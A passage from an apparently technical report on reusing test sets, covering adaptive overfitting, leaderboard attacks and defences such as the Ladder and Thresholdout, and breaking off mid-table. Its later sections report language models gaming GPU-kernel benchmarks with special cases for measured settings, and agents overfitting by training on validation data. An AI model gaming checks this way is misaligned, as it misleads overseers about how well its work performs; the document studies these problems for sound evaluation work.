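Incorrect answer labels make the problem worse. Suppose 10% of cases have random labels, each equally likely to be right or wrong, and the model makes real errors on another 1% of all cases. No model can predict a random label, so half of the randomly labelled cases, 5% of the total, will count as failures. They make up five-sixths of the failures testers find. If the next round's data are half original cases and half failures, about 47% will have random labels, up from 10%. Shirali and colleagues prove that such cases can remain a substantial share of the data for many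 rounds, which leaves less weight for the cases a model could learn.

The rounds of Adversarial NLI show a similar trend. Other people did not confirm the writer's label for 38% of the apparent model errors in round one and 51% in rounds two and three. Genuine errors became rarer as the models improved, so doubtful labels made up a larger share of the apparent errors.

The same would happen to the chatbot's developer if her judge wrongly failed 2% of good answers. These mistakes would make up about 7% of the failures she collects if the true failure rate were 20%, but about 66% if it were 1%. At the 1% rate, she would be retraining the chatbot mostly on good answers. Nie and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues both paid people to check the labels, which matters more as the model improves.

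### Evaluators that write new questions

Some recent systems use a language model to write the questions. In *MACEval* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one model questions another and increases the difficulty until the second model gets every question at some level wrong. The score is the sum of the accuracies at each level, so a model with 100%, 90% and 50% on three levels, then 0% on the fourth, scores 2.4. Difficulty has a fixed definition, such as the number of nodes in a tree that the model must traverse. Better models face harder questions, but a given level is meant to be the same for every model, which avoids much of the difficulty of comparing scores from targeted tests.

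Scores still depend on which interviewer writes the questions. On the tree task, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 2.6 and 3.3 across four interviewers.

Chen and colleagues tested the stability of their scores on one unchanged model, Qwen2.5-72B, by running the evaluation repeatedly with 10 questions per level and again with 20. On the tree task, the reported 95% interval was 2.412 to 2.462 with 10 questions and 2.427 to 2.457 with 20. On a task with masked text, the intervals were 4.244 to 4.256 and 4.246 to 4.253. Neither task showed a significant difference between 10 and 20 questions. Because the model stayed the same, this comparison does not test whether scores remain comparable after the model changes.

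The intervals are also surprisingly narrow. With ten runs and ten independent questions per level, the average score of 2.44 on the tree task should have a margin of at least ±0.1, about four times the reported margin. Questions that closely resemble one another could explain this. In a separate check, Chen and colleagues found that 52% of the questions generated for this task were redundant or broke the required format. Ten questions per level may therefore be enough to reproduce the score with the same interviewer, but this does not show that they measure the model's general ability that precisely.

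JudgeAgent, the system behind the training experiment with leaked questions, asks the target a small batch of questions from an existing test. It then asks follow-up questions whose difficulty depends on the answers, and writes suggestions about the gaps it finds. The target answers the original questions again with these suggestions in its prompt. Shi and colleagues report that the first round of follow-ups raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on MultiHop-RAG by 2.04 points, the second by 1.13, the third by 0.71 and the last by 0.23. They conclude that extra rounds bring diminishing returns, and use three.

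These figures measure how much more useful the suggestions became with each round of follow-ups. Nobody retrained the model between rounds, so the figures do not measure how quickly repeated repair improves a model. The later gains are also small. MultiHop-RAG has 2,556 questions, so a gain of 0.23 points is about six questions. After three rounds, about 12% of the answers had changed from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. If a similar share changed between one round and the next, each gain would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and neither of the last two gains would be distinguishable from noise.

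Shi and colleagues repeated all the questions, not just the failed ones, so regression to the mean does not inflate the overall gain. It can inflate the 12% of answers that changed from wrong to right, since some would have changed without any suggestions. A control that repeats the questions without suggestions would show how many. The study includes a partial control on MedQA, a medical exam. GPT-4.1 initially scored 85.0%. Its score rose to 89.8% with suggestions based only on its answers to the original questions, and to 92.4% with suggestions that also drew on the follow-ups, so the adaptive questions accounted for about a third of the gain.

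## In theory, how many times can a test set be reused?

If a developer fixes all her versions in advance, one test set can accurately score a number of versions that grows exponentially with its number of items, n. If she designs versions in response to earlier scores, exact scores can be badly misleading after about n versions. Adding noise to the scores raises the limit to roughly n², and reporting only clear improvements makes it exponential again. These results come from adaptive data analysis, which studies questions chosen after seeing earlier answers from the same data. They cover the worst possible sequence of versions, so scores may be much less misleading in ordinary development.

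### Versions fixed in advance

Suppose the developer has k versions of the chatbot and one random test of n items, and wants every score to be within ε of the true rate. For a single version, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a larger error at no more than 2e^(−2ε²n), whatever the sample size. The chance that at least one of the k versions has a larger error is at most the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the union bound:

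P(any error above ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

With 1,000 items, the margin is 4.3 points for one version, 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. The number of versions has little effect because the formula uses only its logarithm. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that no method can avoid an error of order √(log(k)/n) for k versions and n items, even when the versions are fixed in advance.

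Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the test items had no influence on the version being tested. This assumption fails as soon as the developer uses a score to design her next version. If the items happened to favour short answers, for example, she might make the chatbot's answers shorter, and the same items would favour the new version too.

The union bound still covers this case if it includes every version the developer might have submitted. A test of 1,000 items has 1,001 possible scores, so her second version could be any of 1,001, depending on the first score, and her hundredth could be any of 1,001⁹⁹. The logarithm of this number is about 684, which gives a margin of 59 points for the hundredth version, too wide to be useful. The margin now grows with the square root of k instead of the square root of its logarithm.

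### The majority-vote attack

A simple attack shows the problem is real. Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions and the correct answers are set by coin flips, so no model can truly do better than 50%. The developer submits k random answer sheets without reading the questions. Whenever a sheet scores below half, she flips all its answers. For each question, her final sheet gives the majority answer among the k sheets after these flips.

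Before flipping, a sheet's score has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n around 50%. Flipping turns every shortfall into an equal surplus, so the average score becomes

0.5 + 0.4/√n

because a bell curve's average distance from its centre is 0.8 standard deviations. With 1,000 questions, each sheet is now right on about 51.3% of them.

For any one question, the expected number of correct votes among k sheets is 0.4k/√n above half. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of 0.5√k, so its average lies 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations above the halfway mark. Near its centre, a standard bell curve has a height of 0.4, so this shift raises the chance of a correct majority by 0.4 × 0.8√(k/n):

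expected accuracy ≈ 0.5 + 0.32√(k/n)

With 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, the final sheet scores about 60%, although it would score 50% on new questions. The approximation holds only while k/n is small, but the score keeps rising with more submissions and would reach about 79% with 1,000.

The best of the 100 random sheets would score only about 54%, so combining the sheets inflates the score more than picking the best one. The attack also needs very little adaptivity, because the developer could write all 100 random sheets in advance and only the final sheet depends on the scores.

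Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the sheets that score below half instead of flipping them. This leaves about half as many votes, and the resulting score in the same example is roughly 57%. Rounding the scores does not prevent the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain still grows with √(k/n) when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 questions.

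A developer can do something similar without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the labels. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, a check that looks like good practice, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data.

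A chatbot developer follows much the same procedure when they try 100 small changes to the instructions and combine those that raised the score. Changes to instructions don't combine as neatly as votes, so the false gain would probably be smaller.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

Since the bound depends on how many versions the developer might have submitted, one defence is to give her less information. If all the feedback she receives can take at most 2ᵇ different forms, it contains b bits, and she can arrive at no more than 2ᵇ final versions. Dwork and colleagues call this a description-length bound. The margin for the final version becomes

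ε = √((0.69b + 3.7)/(2n))

An exact score on 1,000 items carries about ten bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one, and a series of them carries much less than one bit per answer if nearly all are the same. Suppose the developer asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the program stops answering after the fifth "no". There are about 8 trillion possible sequences of answers, which amounts to 43 bits. With 10,000 items, the margin is about 4 points, compared with 19 points if all 1,000 answers could go either way.

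Dwork and colleagues use this idea in SparseValidate, a program that allows many checks as long as few of them reveal a problem. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) covers the opposite case, where a researcher expects most ideas to fail. She learns only whether each idea passes on the holdout, and stops after a few have passed.

For the chatbot, the question might be whether a version fails on less than 5% of the holdout. Every answer is "no" until a version passes, so the developer could in principle have listed in advance every version she would try. The versions can therefore be treated as fixed, and the first formula applies. With 1,000 items and up to 10,000 attempts, she can be 95% confident that the first version to pass has a true failure rate below 13%, which is the 5% cut-off plus a margin of 8 points. The next section covers an experiment that gave research agents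 one-bit feedback.

A developer who gets a "no" doesn't learn how close she came. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that she explore freely on separate data and keep another small holdout to measure how well the successful ideas perform.

### The Ladder

In a competition, entrants want a score as well as a verdict. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a step size chosen by the organiser. Suppose the step is 2 percentage points and the best published failure rate is 20%. If the next version fails on 19% of the items, the leaderboard still shows 20%. If a later version fails on 17.7%, the improvement exceeds the step, so the leaderboard shows 18%, the nearest multiple of 2.

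A failure rate can fall by 2 points at most 50 times. A list of which submissions changed the score, and what the new scores were, describes the leaderboard's entire history. By Blum and Hardt's count, this list takes about 920 bits for 1,000 submissions and 1,430 bits for a million. Exact scores on 1,000 items would take about 10,000 bits for 1,000 submissions and 10 million bits for a million.

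The step size involves a trade-off. A large step hides real improvements, while a small one allows more updates. With a step of η, there are up to 1/η updates, and each takes roughly log k bits to describe. The sampling error is therefore about √(log(k)/(ηn)). The total error is smallest when this is about equal to the step itself, so that η³ is about log(k)/n:

error ≈ (log(k)/n)^(1/3)

The number of items needed thus grows only with log k, as it does for versions fixed in advance, but it depends more steeply on precision: halving the error takes eight times as many items instead of four. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced this factor of eight to about 5.7 with a randomised version of the method, and showed that any further improvement would bring progress on the general problem of answering adaptive queries.

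By Blum and Hardt's count, the guarantee requires about 128,000 test items to keep the best published score within 7 points of the truth over 1,000 submissions, with a step of 2 points. A million submissions would require about 200,000 items.

The method performed much better than this in simulations. Blum and Hardt tested a version that automatically sets its step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They attacked a leaderboard with 4,000 coin-flip labels, adapting the attack to combine only the random submissions that set a new record. The bias was no larger than the best of the same number of random submissions would produce by luck. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so the attacker had few submissions to combine.

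They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, with a few neighbouring places changed among the top ten. This suggests the method loses little useful information. The replay does not test how well the Ladder protects against overfitting, because the original competition showed little of it.

The Ladder limits what each account learns, so people who open several accounts and pool their results can learn more. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder estimates only the best result so far, so a developer who wants the failure rate of a version that didn't improve on that result needs another method.

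### Why noise protects a test set

Adding noise to reported scores makes it harder to learn about particular items. On a test with 1,000 coin-flip answers, the scores of random sheets have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the majority-vote attack relies on these small differences. If the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to every reported score, the developer often flips the wrong sheets, and her gain from 100 submissions falls from 10 points to 3. She would need 11 times as many submissions to gain 10 points again.

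The general argument uses differential privacy, a standard developed to protect people whose records are in a database. An analysis meets this standard if replacing any one record, here a test item, hardly changes the probability of any outcome.

Suppose replacing one test item can change the probability of each possible final version by at most 5%. If the evaluator had drawn a different item in place of item 7, the developer would have reached each final version with almost the same probability, and the original item 7 would have been new to all of them. The final version's chance of answering item 7 correctly is therefore at most 1.05 times its chance on a new item. The same is true of every item, so a version that is right on 50% of new items can average at most 52.5% on the test. This limit holds however the developer uses the noisy scores, because processing them further cannot reveal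 more about the items.

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a stronger form of this result, in which errors are small on average and also unlikely to be large. They also show that with independent noise on each answer, the number of items needed grows roughly with the square root of k.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the noise is about as large as the acceptable error, ε. Replacing one item changes an exact score by at most 1/n, so each answer reveals about 1/(nε) about that item, measured against the noise. Some answers point towards the item being in the test and others point away from it. After k answers, these clues typically add up to √k/(nε), not k/(nε). Keeping the total below about ε requires

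n ≥ √k/ε²

up to constants and logarithms.

### Thresholdout

Noise on every answer wastes precision if most versions do not overfit. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout, described in the holdout-reuse paper, saves it for the versions that do. The developer has a development set that she can use freely, while only the program can see the holdout. For each version, the program takes these steps:

1. It calculates the version's score on both sets.
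2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it reports the development score.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't learn the exact holdout score by finding where the answer changes.

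Suppose a version fails on 12% of the development set and 14% of the holdout. The program reports 12%, and the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If the next version fails on 6% of the development set and 15% of the holdout, the program might report 15.8%, which is the holdout score plus noise. She learns that her last change did not carry over to new prompts, but because of the noise she can't tell which prompts were responsible.

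The number of versions can be exponential in n, the number of holdout items, as long as the number that overfit stays well below n². But the constants in the proof are very large. Keeping 100 answers within 10 points of the truth, with a budget of ten overfit versions, would take about 14 million holdout items.

Dwork and colleagues used much weaker settings in their simulation with 10,000 holdout examples, and Thresholdout still prevented nearly all the overfitting that had produced the 63% score. When they made 20 of the 10,000 attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. These results are encouraging, but they cover one analyst's procedure on artificial data, and the formal guarantee does not apply with such weak settings.

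### Adapting only between rounds

A developer often tests several versions at once and decides what to change only after seeing all their scores. If she works in r rounds, she can divide the test set into r parts and use a new part in each round. She chooses each round's versions before seeing any results from that round's part, so the first formula applies within the round.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 versions in five rounds of 20 and wants every score to be within 5 points of its true value, with 95% confidence overall. Each round needs about 1,660 new items, or 8,300 in total. If she had fixed all the versions in advance, 1,660 items would have been enough for the whole project. Giving every version its own new items would take 166,000. Dwork and colleagues also describe a method whose data requirement grows similarly. It doesn't need to know where the rounds begin, and it uses up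 data only when adaptivity causes overfitting.

The table compares how the number of items needed scales with the number of versions, k, and the acceptable error, ε. It leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, so it cannot be used to calculate the sample size for a particular project.

| What the developer sees | Growth in items needed |
|---|---|
| Scores for versions fixed in advance | log(k)/ε² |
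| Exact scores, each of which can influence the next version | k/ε² |
| Scores in r rounds, with new items each round | r log(k)/ε² |
| Scores with independent noise | √k/ε² |
| The best score so far, from the Ladder | log(k)/ε³ |

The majority-vote attack gives a rough idea of the constant for exact scores. The test needs about 40 items per submission to keep the attack's false gain below 5 points.

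### Limits on any defence

Adding noise to the answers lets a test set of n samples answer about n² adaptive queries, where each query is for the average of some yes-or-no property over the population. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no efficient method can answer about n³ such queries accurately. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to about n², so no efficient method can do much better than adding noise.

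Both results assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of items and the number of yes-or-no attributes that describe each item. The results also require enough attributes that the number of possible items grows faster than any fixed power of n. Otherwise, a moderately large test could represent almost the whole population.

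Steinke and Ullman also prove a limit of about n² that needs no assumption about cryptography and holds even with unlimited computing time. It applies when each item has about n² attributes, or a million for a test of 1,000 items.

Between these two cases, a very slow method can do better. Dwork and colleagues describe one that answers a nearly exponential number of queries, but its running time grows with the number of possible items. A 100-token prompt with 100,000 choices for each token has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible forms, so the method is of no practical use for language models.

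The proofs assume an analyst who already knows the true population and uses her queries to find out which items are in the test. They adapt a technique for tracing pirated films, in which each customer receives a copy with different hidden marks. Each test item corresponds to a customer, and the answers gradually reveal which items the program holds. The analyst can then ask about a property that those items share but most of the population lacks. A real developer who knew the population would not need the test. The proofs therefore show what no method can guarantee for every analyst, but they give little indication of how quickly an ordinary project will overfit.

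The Ladder avoids these limits because it only has to be right about the best score so far, rather than answer every query. Blum and Hardt suggest that this may also explain why reusing a test set sometimes causes little overfitting in practice. Researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect using the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes exact scores.

### Many ways to be best

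That explanation assumes everyone agrees on what "best" means. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks with several criteria, such as separate failure rates for different behaviours. A user can choose how much weight to give each criterion, and the leaderboard reports the best weighted score so far.

Their three-profile example has two criteria, which here could be the rates of invented sources and needless refusals. The developer submits versions A, B and C in that order.

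| Version | Invented sources | Needless refusals | Score with equal weights | Score on refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

With equal weights, B beats A by 10 points and becomes the new best. C scores 50%, so a Ladder with equal weights would publish nothing about it. But for a user who cares only about refusals, C beats B by 30 points. All three versions have now been best under some weighting, and each time the leaderboard has released a new score.

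Each of these scores depends partly on luck in which items the test contains, and the developer can exploit that luck as in the majority-vote attack. With one ranking, only a limited number of versions can set a clear record. If each record must improve on the last by at least 10 points, at most 11 versions in a sequence can set one, from 100% down to 0%. With many possible weightings, a version can be mediocre under most of them and still set a record under one.

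Allouah and Duchi call the length of the longest such sequence the frontier capacity. They prove that it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, even when every record must win by a fixed margin, so about log k criteria are enough for each of k versions to become the best in turn. The leaderboard then releases new information about every version, which makes the problem as hard as answering k general adaptive queries.

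For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of items needed in the worst case depends on the number of criteria, d:

- If d stays fixed as the number of versions grows, the need grows with log k.
- If d is at least a constant multiple of log k, the need grows with √k.

Between these cases, the penalty for adaptivity grows exponentially with d until it reaches √k. The theorem does not give a useful value for the constant, so an evaluator cannot use it to judge whether 10 or 50 categories are too many for her project. In one simulation, Allouah and Duchi needed 36 criteria to let 4,096 versions take the lead one after another. The leaderboard's error on 2,000 items was then more than four times as large as with a single fixed weighting.

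Hiding the scores and naming only the winner does not remove the worst case. The developer can submit a version with an unknown score alongside one with a known score and see which wins. She can then narrow down the unknown score by adjusting the known one and repeating the comparison. Ten comparisons reduce the range by a factor of about 1,000, so the number of items needed still grows with √k.

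Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder stores a version's scores only if the version clearly beats all the stored versions under at least one allowed weighting of the criteria, and it adds noise to both the comparison and the stored scores. It has to consider every allowed weighting because a version that is no improvement under the current user's weighting may be the best under the next user's. The guarantee requires many more items as criteria are added. Halving the error takes about 23 times as many items when there are five criteria and 128 times as many when there are ten.

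### Reports with many category scores

A report on a chatbot's behaviour might give failure rates for 20 categories. A developer who receives such a report for every version gets more information than the theorem's leaderboard provides, because she can calculate the score under any weighting of the categories. Evidence that a single overall score has stayed reliable through years of reuse therefore does not show that the category scores would. Allouah and Duchi's experiments on language-model benchmarks, covered in the next section, show that this weakness can be exploited on real data, but they do not establish how often it affects ordinary development.

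In theory, the developer can reduce the risk by committing to one weighting in advance and seeing only the combined score. The number of categories then no longer matters, and the ordinary Ladder applies. She can still study the categories on a separate development set.

If the developer needs category results from the holdout, comparing versions on one category at a time is safer than allowing comparisons on any mixture of categories. With 20 categories and a minimum improvement of 5 points, at most 401 versions can set a record in some category, compared with 21 for a single score. This limit grows in proportion to the number of categories instead of exponentially. It holds only if she sees nothing but new records, so showing her a full table for every version would remove the protection.

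Publishing all the category scores once, after development has ended, causes no adaptive overfitting. The main problem is the small number of items in each category. If a test of 1,000 items has 50 in each of 20 categories, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 19 points for a single category and 26 points for all 20 at once.

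## How much overfitting do reused test sets show in practice?

In experiments that imitate ordinary model development, reusing a test set has usually inflated scores by less than 3 percentage points and hardly changed rankings. Errors have been much larger when a test covered only a few settings, when developers could see the test items, and when researchers deliberately attacked a benchmark. Almost all this evidence comes from capability tests, so it supports only weak conclusions about behaviour tests.

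### New versions of old tests

A model may do worse on a new test than on an old one because of adaptive overfitting to the old items, or because the new items are harder or differ in some other way (distribution shift).

In 2019, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of the fall to distribution shift. It notes that the models kept their ranking and that accuracy on the new tests rose roughly linearly with accuracy on the old ones.

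The ranking matters because overfitting should grow with reuse. Suppose an early model scored 70% on the old test and a later one, built after years of feedback, scored 80%. If the new test is only harder, they might score 58% and 68% on it. If the later model's gain came from adapting to the old items, its lead would shrink or disappear. In the real results, later models kept most of their gains. All the models could still share some overfitting, for example from a training recipe that everyone copied, because that would lower all their new scores together.

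Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, uses two test sets. During a competition, a public leaderboard shows entrants' scores on one set, and the other decides the final ranking. This provides a cleaner comparison because the two sets usually come from the same data, so distribution shift is less of a concern. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared results on the two sets in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

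### Choosing settings on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much choosing a model by its test score inflates that score. They trained eight types of model on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs for each combination. In each run, they trained 30 models with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate, which made 36,000 models in all. They then picked the best of the 30 twice, once by validation score and once by test score. The inflation is the difference between the two picks' test scores.

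| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation (points) | Range across model types (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| MNIST-1D (artificial signals) | 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| RTE (language inference) | 2,767 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 |

The average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, so Fregonara and colleagues describe it as mild. However, averaging over many runs reduces random variation but not the inflation, which always has the same sign.

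When every model type used the test set in this way, the rankings were identical on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of adjacent model types swapped places. The comparison was much less fair when one model type used the test set and its rivals used the validation set, with 18 of the 40 gaining at least one place.

Random search draws its settings independently of earlier scores, so the inflation in this study came only from picking the highest score.

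### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the chatbot's instructions, and all of them fail on exactly 20% of prompts. She tests each version on its own random sample of 500 prompts, so each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. The best of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations from the mean, so the best-scoring version will appear to fail about 16.7% of the time, 3.3 points below its true rate. This bias is called the winner's curse, and it occurs even if she wrote all 20 versions before testing any of them.

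The bias is smaller if she tests every version on the same 500 prompts, because the prompts' shared difficulty cancels, as in a paired comparison. If the versions have the same failure probability on each prompt, only the within-prompt variance, W, matters:

expected inflation = 1.87 × √(W/n)

If half the variance is within prompts, W is 0.08 and the inflation is 2.4 points. The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, as the multiplier is 0.85 for three versions and 2.25 for 50.

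Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated this situation with 500 items and candidates that all had a true score of 59.6%. The highest score was too high by 1.5 points with three candidates, 3.7 with 20 (the formula gives 3.6) and 4.0 with 50. When they compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and one with three, the system with 50 appeared better in 94% of trials.

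Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the bias, because a version that is much better than the others would win without any luck.

### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called SIREN, which starts after tuning has finished:

1. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. She takes evaluation items that played no part in the tuning and splits them at random into two halves.
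3. Each candidate gets a weight based on its score on the first half, with more weight for better scores.
4. She applies these weights to the candidates' scores on the second half.
5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 for ten random splits and averages the results.

A candidate that was lucky on the first half gets too much weight, but its luck does not carry over to the second half.

To produce a confidence interval, SIREN estimates how much each item affected the final score, both through the weights and through the scores on the second half. It then multiplies these effects by random numbers 2,000 times and measures how much the total varies. This bootstrap doesn't require any new tuning. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items, the 95% intervals contained the target 93.9% to 95.9% of the time.

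SIREN uses weights because picking the best candidate in each split makes the interval unreliable. When two candidates are nearly equal, the winner changes from split to split, and the bootstrap does not account for this variation. In the simulations, coverage fell as low as 89.8% when the best candidate was picked in each split, but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with weights.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on maths and law questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. They used 11 open-weight models, four tuning budgets and two methods of improving prompts automatically (random search and a program called DSPy). The table shows how far each reported score was from a reference value, averaged over models and budgets.

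| Subject and tuning method | Score of the best candidate (points) | SIREN (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

These figures are weaker evidence for SIREN than they appear, because the reference is the average result of SIREN's own weighting rule over 100,000 random splits. At the setting used here, that rule gives a candidate scoring 40% only about 1.1 times the weight of one scoring 30%. For a shortlist of those two, SIREN would report about 35%, although the developer would presumably release the better one. Much of the gap in the table may therefore reflect the difference between the best candidate and an average one rather than bias.

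In a separate analysis that supports this reading, Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the performance of its own selection rule on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for reporting the best candidate and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods were right about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. The winner's curse was small in these experiments, and SIREN was no more accurate than the simple method. A sharper setting would put nearly all the weight on the best candidate, but the problem with close candidates would then return.

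### Research agents that adapt to scores

An agent that reads each score before deciding what to try next is a harder test of reuse. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu gave agents based on Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting people's preferences between answers. An agent could make up to several hundred attempts at a task and saw its validation score after each one. Scores on a hidden holdout stayed close to the validation scores throughout all eight tasks.

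The researchers suspected that successful strategies are too simple to contain much information about particular validation items. To test this, they had another agent compress each record-setting strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then followed the short prompt, using the training data but not the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, its validation score was no more than 5% worse than the original strategy's. Two of the exceptions were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. The researchers also tried a blank prompt on six tasks. Fresh agents given it did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, which shows that the short prompts carried useful information.

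This result supports the explanation but gives only a weak guarantee about the scores. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁶⁰ different 32-token prompts. If any of them could have been the final strategy, the union bound for 5,000 validation items gives a margin of about 19 points. The margin also applies to the fresh agent's model, not the original.

A second experiment gives a much tighter guarantee. The agent learned only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best, which is a one-bit version of the Ladder. It could make up to 50 attempts and had to stop after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, so there are about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 items and 95% confidence for all seven models together, the error is at most 2.4 points for the first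 model and 4.7 for the seventh.

A more precise calculation for right-or-wrong scores reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, which had 5,000 to 50,000 validation items. The observed differences between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points. Agents with one-bit feedback did as well as agents with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. But the agents with full scores did not overfit either, so the experiment does not show that one-bit feedback prevented overfitting.

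### Programs that recognise the test

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) found much more overfitting when language models optimised GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) worked on 22 tasks. In each round, a model rewrote the best program so far, saw how fast the new version ran on a few settings, such as input sizes, and kept it if the overall score improved. After 10 to 15 rounds, the final program ran once on a setting that the search had not used. Nobody asked the models to cheat, and the instructions required programs that worked on other settings too.

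In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured settings. In 16 of these searches, the improvement did not carry over to the new setting.

| Cause of failure | Searches | Example: speed relative to the starting program |
|---|---|---|
| Program tuned only for the measured settings | 9 | 2.95 times as fast on measured settings, 0.23 times on the new one |
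| Wrong answers on the new setting | 2 | 36.5 times as fast on measured settings, incorrect on the new one |
| Strategy suited to the measured data | 3 | 6.87 times as fast on measured settings, 1.02 times on the new one |
| No room for improvement on the new setting | 2 | 1.40 times as fast on measured settings, 1.01 times on the new one |

The last two failures are benign because the starting program already ran close to the hardware's limit on the new setting, so a better program could not run much faster. That leaves 14 cases of overfitting, or 26% of the wins. Four other programs passed the final check with a special case for the new setting, which the task description had mentioned. When Gallego removed such mentions and repeated the searches, about as many programs passed overall, but GPT-5.5's program for one task fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the starting program's speed on the new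 setting.

Some programs explicitly checked for a measured value. In one task, all the measured settings had a parameter equal to 2, and Claude wrote a fast path for that value. The program became 8.14 times as fast on those settings but slower than the original when the parameter was 3. In another case, Claude added no such check but rewrote a shared routine in a way that suited the measured settings, and the program ran at a third of its original speed on the new setting.

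Sixteen of the 53 wins failed, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 20% to 44% for the failure rate, even if the wins are treated as independent. Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of model and task once. When he repeated three of Claude's searches, the one that had produced the program with the fast path again produced a program that lost about 11% of its speed on the new setting, but because of a different special case. One of the other two wins did not recur.

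### Deliberate overfitting

In their stress tests, Bertran and colleagues told the agents to get the highest possible validation score and let them read the validation examples and answers. They also shrank the validation set on five of the eight tasks, for example from 5,000 images to 200 on CIFAR-10. The validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

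The agents did this mainly by training on the validation examples, which is a more direct form of leakage than learning from scores. The 38 cases therefore do not measure how much overfitting ordinary feedback would cause. The compression test can detect the problem, however. When fresh agents followed 128-token summaries without the validation data, they failed to reproduce the score at every one of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64.

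Allouah and Duchi attacked benchmarks using only feedback from the leaderboard. They took stored results from four language-model benchmarks and, for each benchmark, chose two models with different strengths. They submitted thousands of random routers, rules that decide which of the two models answers each question, and combined the successful ones by majority vote into a final router. One version of the leaderboard showed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. The other showed a router's score in every category unless an earlier submission was at least as good in all of them and better in at least one.

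Allouah and Duchi measured overfitting in each trial as the largest gap between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives the gap that one trial in ten exceeded. A false winner is a final router that beat all the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Gap with overall score (points) | Gap with category scores (points) | False winners with overall score | False winners with category scores |
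|---|---|---|---|---|
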